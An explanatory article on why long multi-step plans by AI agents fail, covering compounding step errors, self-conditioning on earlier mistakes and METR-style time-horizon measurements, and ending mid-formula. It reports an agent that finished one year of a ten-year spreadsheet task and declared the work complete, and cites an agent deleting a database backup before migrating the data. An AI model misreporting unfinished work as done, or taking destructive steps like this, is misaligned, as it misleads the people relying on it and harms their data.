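# How long plans fail, and whether more capable AI agents plan more reliably

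## What a long plan is and how small risks multiply

A plan is a sequence of steps towards a goal, chosen before anyone carries them out. A long plan has many steps and can fail at any of them, so its chance of success tends to drop as steps are added, even when each step is almost certain to succeed. Engineers met this problem in machines with many parts, and forecasters meet it when they estimate the probability of an event that requires several others to happen first. It now matters for AI because AI models work through long tasks with little supervision, and much of their usefulness depends on how often they complete them.

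### A task of twenty steps

Suppose students have emailed a teacher their answers to a programming exercise, and the teacher asks an AI model to grade them. The model has to find the submissions in the inbox, download each program, run it to check for errors, and enter a grade on Canvas, a website for managing courses. A correct program gets ten points and an incorrect one gets zero. If a student has sent several versions, only the latest counts. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of AI models on this job and 107 others involving email, spreadsheets, online shops and similar software. The jobs take around 20 rounds of tool use on average.

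A sensible plan for grading a class of five students has twenty steps. The model reads the requirements, looks up the students' ID numbers, searches the inbox and sets aside outdated versions of their programs. Then it downloads, runs and grades each student's program, which takes fifteen steps, and reports that it has finished.

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, using tools and seeing the results. Execution means carrying out the steps of a plan, whether or not the plan is good. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the step error rate is the chance that a single step goes wrong.

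*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from execution with the example of booking a flight. Planning is deciding to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. Execution is looking up those facts and combining them correctly. Sinha and colleagues argue that other researchers have mistaken execution errors for failures of reasoning or planning.

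Li and colleagues describe two failures that show why the difference matters. In one task, the agent had to pick the best of ten saved versions of an AI model, write its test scores into a description file and upload everything to a public site. Claude 4 Sonnet worked out that it would have to run the tests itself, and it found the right version. It still failed, after 47 tool calls, because its plan left out the step of uploading the images that the description file displayed. In another task, the request supplied a sound plan, which was to analyse the pop charts of the 1940s and make one spreadsheet page for each year, but Grok Code Fast 1 didn't finish carrying it out. It did 1940, stopped at its 66th turn and declared the work complete, adding that the same steps would work for 1941 to 1949.

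The missing images were a fatal error, one that ends the attempt. A repairable error is one the agent can still notice and fix. Whether a mistake is fatal or repairable often depends on whether anything signals it. Li and colleagues set up their software to send the agent a message when a tool call failed, so that it could try something else, but forgetting to upload a file produces no such message.

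### Fixed plans and revised plans

An agent can settle its whole plan at the start or revise it as results come in. Engineers call the fixed approach *open-loop*. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for an agent that looks at the situation once and then carries out a predetermined sequence of actions, whatever happens along the way. HuggingGPT, an early system that split a user's request into a list of jobs for other AI models, worked like this. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) describes the alternative, a loop in which the agent drafts a plan, takes one action, reads the result and revises the plan before choosing its next action. This revision, called replanning, lets the agent drop a step that has proved infeasible or correct a wrong assumption. If one student has attached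 a compressed folder where the teacher expected a program, an agent with a fixed plan tries to run a file that is not there, while an agent that replans can unpack the folder first.

Agents don't always follow their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three language models to declare a plan and then let them act one step at a time with the plan in view. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, carried out all its declared steps in order in 39% of runs when the plan had four or five steps, and in 6% when it had more than ten. Some of that drop comes from the measure itself, because a single missing step breaks the match and longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent may also leave its plan because it has learned something on the way, so leaving the plan doesn't always mean failing. But when the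 researchers used software that enforced the kind of plan the model had declared, success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs, so much of the trouble was in execution. The models also had trouble choosing what kind of plan to use. When they could pick between a fixed plan, a step-by-step one, a division into subgoals and a search over several candidate plans, they did worse than if they had always used whichever kind worked best on that set of tasks.

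### What makes a task long

Counting the steps in a plan is awkward because the same work ("grade the class") can be one step or fifteen. The most common measure of length is time, as used in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each agent six runs at every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% time horizon is shorter.

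A large amount of work can consist of many short tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times", because a thousand people, or copies of a model, could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

An agent that gets 95% of separate problems right will answer about 950 out of a thousand correctly, and whoever checks the answers can send back the rest. If each problem instead depended on the answer to the one before, the chance of a correct final answer at the same 95% would be effectively zero.

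Long projects may contain less of this chaining than their length suggests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging, since each action depends on everything before it. A month of software work splits fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always does. She compares many big projects to a school test made up of a hundred separate questions that take thirty seconds each. If all big projects divided this way, an agent that was consistent at two-week tasks could keep going on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this quite works, partly because dividing a project also takes work. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the overall picture might itself take two months. The steps within each piece also still depend on one another.

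### The multiplication rule

Take two steps, each with a 95% chance of success. Of a hundred runs, about 95 survive the first step, and of those about 95% survive the second, which leaves 90. Each further step removes another twentieth of the survivors. If a plan has n steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds independently with chance p, the plan succeeds with chance p multiplied by itself n times:

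chance of success = p^n

The twenty-step grading task has a 36% chance of success when each step succeeds with probability p = 0.95, and an 82% chance when p = 0.99. The gap widens quickly over longer plans.

| Chance that one step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 7 in a trillion | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
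| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from setting p^n equal to one half and solving for n, which gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). Write e for the step error rate, so that p = 1 − e. For small e, ln(1 − e) is very nearly −e, and since ln(0.5) is about −0.69 the formula becomes

50% length ≈ 0.69 / e

Halving the step error rate therefore doubles the length of plan that an agent completes half the time. That length is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 steps at 0.5%. For an agent to succeed 80% of the time, the plan must be shorter. Its length is then 0.22 divided by the error rate, instead of 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent with a 1% error rate can manage only 22 steps.

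Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to show that once steps are already reliable, small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. People usually cite p^n as a reason for pessimism about long tasks. Raising step accuracy from 80% to 90% takes the 50% length from about three steps to between six and seven. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% takes the length from 69 steps to 693, but on a test of single steps that gain of less than one percentage point would look like stalling progress.

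The rule also works with time in place of steps. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) applies it using the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. If the hazard rate stays constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, so it could count as able to do a one-day task but not a two-day one.

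This version also avoids having to decide what counts as a step. An hour's task can be split into one block, six blocks of ten minutes, or one of twenty minutes and forty of one minute, and the chance of success is the same, because a shorter block carries proportionately less risk. If the hazard rate is constant, halving it doubles the time horizon at every success rate, including 50% and 80%. If the hazard rate changes during a task, halving it at every point less than doubles the horizons when the rate is rising and more than doubles them when it is falling.

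### Parts in series

Reliability engineers had this rule long before there were AI agents. They call it Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. It applies to machines whose parts are in series, so that the machine stops if any one part stops. If the parts fail independently, the machine's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Two parts with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a machine with a reliability of 0.76, which is lower than that of either part. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka noted that if all n parts have the same reliability p, the machine's reliability is p^n.

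A plan resembles such a machine only under certain conditions. Sinha and colleagues state two of them as simplifying assumptions: every step has the same accuracy, independent of the other steps, and the model never corrects itself, so any error is fatal. They add that neither assumption holds for real models. Every step must also be necessary. If Canvas lists the students by name, the agent in the grading task can look up the ID numbers incorrectly without affecting the result.

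Equal risk is the easiest condition to drop, because we can multiply unequal probabilities too. Suppose nineteen of the twenty steps each succeed 99.9% of the time, and the remaining one, such as deciding which of several emails holds a student's latest version, succeeds 70% of the time. The plan then succeeds 69% of the time. Making the nineteen good steps perfect would raise that to 70%, while improving the bad one to 90% would raise it to 88%. We can learn little about a plan like this by counting its steps. Li and colleagues found something similar when they sorted their tasks into three groups by average number of turns. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 both did better on the group with the most turns than on the middle one. The researchers suspect that agents often fail by stopping before they have explored enough, which can happen in a task of any length.

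The steps of a plan may not be independent. If an agent has to run five students' programs and finds the right command for the first, the other four will probably run too. Suppose the first has a 95% chance of running, and each later one has a 99.9% chance if the first has worked. All five then succeed about 95% of the time, compared with 77% if each had an independent 5% risk of failure.

### More than one way to get there

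Engineers protect a machine by putting parts in parallel, so that the machine runs as long as any one of them does. A plan can have the same feature. If there are m independent routes to a goal and each works with chance q, all of them fail with chance (1 − q)^m, so at least one works with chance

1 − (1 − q)^m

A single route with a 30% chance of working will probably fail. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51% with two such routes, 66% with three and 83% with five.

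A backup for every step makes a long plan far more reliable than a second attempt at the whole plan does, provided that the agent can tell when its first way of doing a step has failed. The twenty-step plan with a 95% chance of success at each step works 36% of the time. Two independent attempts at the whole plan give a 59% chance that at least one succeeds. If each step instead has a second, independent way of being done, a step fails only when both ways fail, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. All twenty steps then succeed 95% of the time.

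An agent's repeated attempts at a task are also not independent. Li and colleagues ran every model three times on each task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, succeeded in 38.6% of runs. If each run had been independent with that same chance of success, the model would have solved 77% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 6% of them all three times. The actual figures were 51.9% and 20.4%. The most likely reason is that an agent can do some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so a second attempt at the latter is unlikely to help. METR reports the same pattern for GPT-5. On tasks about as long as its time horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

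The two figures for Claude 4.5 Sonnet also illustrate the difference between capability, which is what an agent can do at its best, and reliability, which is how consistently it does it. Solving a task at least once in three attempts comes close to measuring capability, while solving it all three times is a better guide to reliability. On these tasks, the first figure was two and a half times the second.

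### The multiple-stage fallacy

So far the chance of each step has been given, but someone who has to guess it can be badly wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2% for the whole. When Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had already passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%, and he went on to win it.

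Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, finds three mistakes in estimates of this kind. The main one is neglecting conditional probability. The chance assigned to each later stage must assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. A candidate who has come through the early stages and is still ahead in March is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought the previous August, so the candidate's chances in the later stages are better than they first seemed. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should correct for this correct too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

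The other two mistakes are simpler. People overlook alternative routes, treating as necessary a stage that the process could skip, and they avoid extreme probabilities. To get the markets' 74% from two stages, a forecaster would have to assign probabilities such as 90% and 80%, which feels rash. Anyone who moves each estimate towards 50% instead can make the total as low as they like by adding stages. The same thing can happen with an agent's plan. If each of the twenty steps has a 99% chance of success but a cautious observer estimates 90%, the observer would give the whole plan a 12% chance when the true figure is 82%.

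Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that one should avoid this style of reasoning altogether. The chance of A, B and C all happening is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. That is a theorem, so the fallacy lies in the numbers people use. Yudkowsky was harshest on Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied about thirty probabilities to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work for him. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman accepted that Yudkowsky had described "a way to screw up predictive modeling". Readers disagreed about whether Kaufman had made the errors Yudkowsky described. One thought none of them were obvious in his figures. Another thought conditioning was the weak point, because if freezing and storage went well against the odds, that would probably be because cryonics had become big and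 successful, and then the later stages would be more likely to succeed too. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke events into stages all the time.

The essay *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a list of alternatives can make an outcome look too likely, the opposite of the error that a list of requirements can cause. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18%. Someone who finds 2% too dismissive and writes 10% for each route gets 65%.

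For AI agents, measurement partly solves this problem. An experimenter can count how often each step succeeds in runs where all the earlier steps went well. Multiplying those frequencies gives the plan's success rate without assuming that the steps are independent. It can be misleading to take the success rate from a test of isolated steps and raise it to the hundredth power to predict the success of a hundred-step plan. The result may be too low, because success at one step can make success at the next more likely, or too high, if steps are harder in the middle of a long run than on a test.

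### What the arithmetic leaves open

We therefore need to measure how failure grows with plan length. The curve p^n is a baseline, and a real agent's success rate may fall faster or more slowly. The rule is the same whoever carries out the plan, so we can't use it to tell whether failure grows with length in the same way for people and AI agents. A person who finds out on Tuesday that Monday's work was wrong can often fix it and carry on, and an agent that did so equally well would have a success curve closer to a person's.

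More capable agents might compensate for the risk of errors as well as reduce it. At a step error rate of 1%, replacing a 100-step plan with a 20-step plan that reaches the same goal raises the chance of success from 37% to 82%, about as much as cutting the error rate fivefold. An agent could also keep the long plan and add checks where it expects to make mistakes. Either choice depends on the agent having some idea of how often it goes wrong. This is a matter of calibration, which is how closely its stated chance of success matches its actual success rate. An agent that believes its error rate is 0.1% when it is really 1% will expect the 100-step plan to work about 90% of the time, and will see little reason to look for a shorter one.

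## Why errors within one run are not independent

The rule p^n assumes that a mistake doesn't change the chance of error in later steps. This is doubtful for a language model, because it continues from everything it has written so far, including its mistakes. An earlier error can make later ones more likely, but the model can also notice the error and fix it.

### LeCun's argument

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that this dooms them. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) drew all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some chance e of leaving the smaller tree, and the argument assumes that a model never gets back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with chance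 (1 − e)^n, so the model drifts off course with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 tokens is 99.996%. LeCun called this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still showing the formula for this calculation in September 2025, with the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

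Nobody disputes the algebra. It rests on the same assumptions as p^n, and Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, questions whether they hold for real systems, in particular the one that a model never recovers from an error. Suppose instead that a model on course goes wrong with chance e at each token, and a model off course gets back with chance r. However long the text, the model's chance of being on course then settles at

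r / (r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 20%, that is 95%. Miranda proposed checking which of the two formulas fits real success rates better, but reported no results.

Some errors are fatal, and LeCun's formula still holds for those. If a model makes an error on 1% of tokens and repairs all but one in a hundred of those errors, it has an even chance of producing about 6,900 tokens without a fatal error, compared with 69 if every error were fatal. Repair of this kind makes the chance of avoiding a fatal error fall much more slowly, but it still falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

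Most tokens also matter much less than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text. The rest are mostly grammar and stock phrases, which get easier to predict as the text grows. If k of the n tokens are key ones, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

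where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the others. Take 1,000 tokens of which 90 are key, with a 1% error rate on those and none elsewhere. The answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens carried the same 1% risk.

That is a big improvement, but the decay is still exponential if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing once the model has made the main decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together. A mistake on a token that depends on distant text is not necessarily fatal, so the 5% to 10% is only a rough guide.

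LeCun's argument has been a poor forecast. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, half of all answers would have gone wrong by about 700 tokens, roughly a page. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that runs on Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens. To have an even chance of staying on course for that long, a model could average at most one unrecoverable error per 29 million tokens or so.

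Continued progress is a better sign than length that a run is going well, since repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 long command-line tasks and found that many runs kept making progress late in the task, including runs that never fully passed. They would not have done so if the model had permanently lost the path to a correct answer.

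Other tasks look more like LeCun's picture. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models build working 3D scenes in code, and GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. But the same model's score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. The model produced one token at a time in both cases, so token-by-token generation can't fully explain the fall.

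### Compounding error in imitation learning

One error may lead to another, which LeCun's formula doesn't account for. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, suggests why. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, who stays in the middle of the lane. If the program drifts towards the verge, it sees a view that the recordings don't contain. It has no example of how to steer back, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further.

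Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when a program learns to imitate an expert, its expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into, and the task lasts T steps. In the worst case, after one mistake the program gets every remaining step wrong. A longer task gives it more chances to make that first mistake and more steps to get wrong afterwards, so the expected total can be up to about εT². At an error rate of 0.1%, a program that never recovers makes on average about 5 mistakes in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the program act for itself and having the expert show it what to do in the situations it reached.

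*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes between the sum of errors over all steps and whether the whole answer is an exact match. The quadratic growth applies to the sum, while LeCun's score is the exact match.

Language models learn in a similar way at first. In training, a model predicts each token of a text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues from its own output. A model commenting on a chess game might write that a player has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain that mistake, so the model has seen few examples of how to continue after it and may carry on as if the queen were gone.

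Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that simply copying an expert need not lead to quadratic growth. They studied programs trained with log loss, which penalises a program more heavily the less probability it gave to what the expert did. Developers use the same loss to train language models on text. With log loss, the number of demonstrations a program needs doesn't depend on the length of the task if two conditions hold. The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the task is, as it does when the program either passes or fails. The behaviour to be learned must also not become more complicated as the task gets longer, as when one set of habits works throughout rather than each step needing its own rule. If the reward instead builds up step by step, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the reward lost relative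 to the expert grows in proportion to the length of the task.

Both results can be true because Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, while in Foster, Block and Misra's setting it falls as the task gets longer. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same behaviour, and the lower error rate cancels one factor of T. But this requires demonstrations as long as the task and a program capable of behaving as the expert does. The theorem is therefore little reason to expect that a model that learned from short documents will be reliable over a long project.

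### A test of execution alone

Sinha and colleagues looked for compounding errors in language models on a task that supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so only execution could go wrong. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan was a sequence of these words, given one per turn. In each turn the model looked up the word's number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after both is 57.

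The first models they tested had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have had a better than even chance of getting through 68. The models had almost no trouble looking up a number or adding two numbers when they did each separately, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

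Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn on its own, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong. If a model has reported 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 5, then 65 counts as correct. By this measure, too, accuracy fell as the turns went by, whereas p^n requires the same accuracy at every step.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They called this further drop self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context, the text it works from, contains its own earlier mistakes. Their explanation is that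 models are trained to produce the most likely continuation, which may be another mistake when the text so far is full of them.

Larger models lasted for more turns but were still prone to self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but got worse as the researchers planted more errors in it. By contrast, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept a steady accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. In their written reasoning, they seemed to work out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Gemma models that lacked this training but were instructed to write out their steps still conditioned on their errors. Models that didn't reason did better when the researchers deleted all but the most recent turns, as one would expect if old mistakes were causing new ones.

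Another experiment gave models many words at once and asked for the final total, to find the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model got past six words, not even models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Models could handle much longer lists when they used reasoning.

| Model, reasoning before it answers | Steps completed in one turn |
|---|---|
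| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If every error were fatal and the error rate constant, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. But the task consists of sums, and Sinha and colleagues warn that success on them is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and more than one plan may work.

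### When an earlier error matters

Self-conditioning matters only if the run can continue after an error, because until the first error the history contains none for the model to condition on. It can therefore explain why Qwen3-32B made mistakes more often after its first one, but not why the first usually came within 15 turns.

When an agent grades a class, a wrong grade for the first student needn't affect the others, so self-conditioning would show up as more wrong grades later. Self-conditioning can also turn a repairable error into a failed run by making the agent more likely to make a mistake while repairing it.

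Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in records of agents failing at more realistic tasks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning was involved in 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. They counted cases where an agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output, and they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) describes another problem with such evidence. Difficult tasks cause more errors and also have lower success rates, so an agent may fail after many errors without those errors causing the failure. Planting the errors, as in the running-sum experiment, avoids this problem.

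Agents also recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. *The Cost of Failure*'s warning applies here too, since errors in easy tasks are probably easier to fix.

Which error the agent fixes may also matter. *FoE* (2026) describes the mistakes in a model's written reasoning as a forest, in which one wrong value or assumption leads to more mistakes wherever the model uses it. Correcting the original mistake prevents many later ones, but correcting one of its consequences usually doesn't, because the model can still use the original.

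### Whether newer models still do it

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and asked them to check those solutions and then write a new one. Most of the wrong solutions came from other models, so the effect they measured is similar to self-conditioning but not identical. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a single wrong solution cut the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, from 52% to 18%. The success rates of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro fell by at most 7.5 percentage points on any of four sets of competition problems, and sometimes did not fall at all. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

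Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. In a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four given numbers, their new attempts still resembled the wrong solution in structure.

Reasoning protected models much less here than in the running-sum experiment. Qwen3 models in that experiment ignored their own wrong totals, but Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 competition problems fell from 65% to 41% after it saw one wrong solution. A likely reason is that a model adding numbers doesn't need to study its old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told the models to examine the wrong solutions. Like those models, an agent debugging a program has to read what has already been tried.

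The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on a counter that went up by one each turn. The models kept count over lengths at which they had failed to keep a running sum. On multiple-choice science questions, *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that seven openly available models became more susceptible to earlier mistakes as the number of mistaken turns in the conversation grew, even though the researchers picked the mistakes at random.

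Errors can also become more frequent even when no earlier error caused them. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), reasoning models check their work less often and lose accuracy when their context contains a lot of other material. Adding the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to their reasoning recovered part of the lost accuracy.

Training can make models better at recovering from errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what worked. Continuing from the same 191 points where a tool call had just failed, the trained version corrected the call 41.4% of the time and the original 27.2%. A small model without such training can do even worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of its runs on one set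 of tasks and 96% on another, and recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps.

Self-conditioning therefore seems to be weaker in stronger models, but it hasn't disappeared. The most capable models in the experiments with planted mistakes were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025. How strongly GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 condition on their own errors is still an open question.

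### What goes wrong in long runs

The running-sum task excludes bad plans by design, so it can't measure how often they cause failures in practice. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks that they had lengthened in stages. They used a language model to assign each of the 1,995 failures to one of seven categories, and checked 40 runs by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model agreed with a human expert at 0.84, and two human experts agreed with each other at 0.61.

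Their examples illustrate four ways a run can go wrong:

- **A bad plan.** An agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data.
- **A forgotten constraint.** An agent filters a shop's listings for new items, and many pages later puts a refurbished one in the basket.
- **A wrong belief about the situation.** An agent sees "126 records found" on a page about products and reports that the shop has 126 reviews.
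- **A slip in execution.** An agent finds the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, says that it will report it after visiting the video games page, and keeps clicking until it runs out of steps.

The category that Wang and colleagues call planning error was by far the largest.

| Kind of task | Runs | Failures | Failures classed as planning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 582 | 74.9% |
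| Operating system | 2,146 | 1,282 | 36.7% |
| Databases | 84 | 53 | 79.3% |
| Robot arms (simulated) | 135 | 78 | 94.9% |

By these figures, planning errors make up about 51% of all failures. Combining the paper's separate figures for the two models (64.9% for GPT-5-mini and 46.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet) gives 57%, so the true share is uncertain by several points.

Even so, we can't conclude that half of the failures came from bad plans. Wang and colleagues also count a single wrong action under a sound plan, such as a mistyped command, as a planning error, though it is a failure of execution. In the robot tasks, few failures could be labeled anything else, because the agent writes out its whole plan in advance and the simulator carries it out.

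Wang and colleagues conclude that forgetting constraints is one of the main bottlenecks in long tasks, but their counts don't support this. They attribute 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's to memory limits, meaning that earlier information no longer fitted in the context or was lost in a summary. They classify forgotten constraints separately, as cases where the agent ignored an instruction that was still there. They give no figure for these cases, but their totals leave only 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's for forgotten constraints and false assumptions combined. Claude's failures more often involved its environment (32.5%), such as not noticing that a command had failed, or a misread instruction (16.5%).

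The build-up of earlier errors was the recorded cause of just 0.1% of the operating-system failures and none of the others. But a run in which one mistake leads to five more can be classified as a planning error if the first mistake was a bad decision, so errors may build up more often than these figures show.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorted customer-service tasks for an online shop into four groups by length. In every group, agents made between 88% and 98% of the enquiries they needed to. They knew what to look up in long tasks as well as in short ones, so the researchers attribute the extra failures in long tasks to execution, meaning what the agents did with the information.

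Such studies have to examine what happens within runs, because different causes can produce the same decline in success. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes testing an agent on each stage of a long task separately, using the results to predict its success on the whole task, and comparing that prediction with complete runs. If the agent does worse in complete runs than predicted, something about its history or its situation in the middle of a run is adding difficulty beyond that of the stages themselves.

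## How success falls with task length in measured data

METR's results show how success falls as tasks get longer, across many AI models and tasks that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Researchers have fitted several curves to these results. The curves are similar for tasks near an agent's time horizon but differ widely for very short tasks, on which agents rarely fail. That difference matters for long plans because their steps are short tasks that usually all have to succeed.

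### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. METR has since expanded the set to 228 tasks.

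The researchers began by timing people. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the longer tasks, and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. One slow attempt raises this less than it would raise an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where no suitable times existed, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

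In the original study, each agent made about eight attempts at every task, and each attempt counted as a pass or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, the researchers set a pass mark based on what people had achieved. An agent that made good progress on an eight-hour task but finished below the mark got no credit.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's passes and failures. If t is the length of a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

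chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this is an S-shaped logistic curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. β sets how steeply the curve falls. The fitting procedure looks for the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, such as making crosswords of different sizes.

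Expressed as odds, the formula puts success at (h/t)^β to one, so if β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the model reached at about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so its β was close to 1. The same curve gives the model a 20% chance of success, or odds of one to four, on tasks of about four hours.

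### A half-life for each agent

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simpler curve for the same data. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success on a task of length t is

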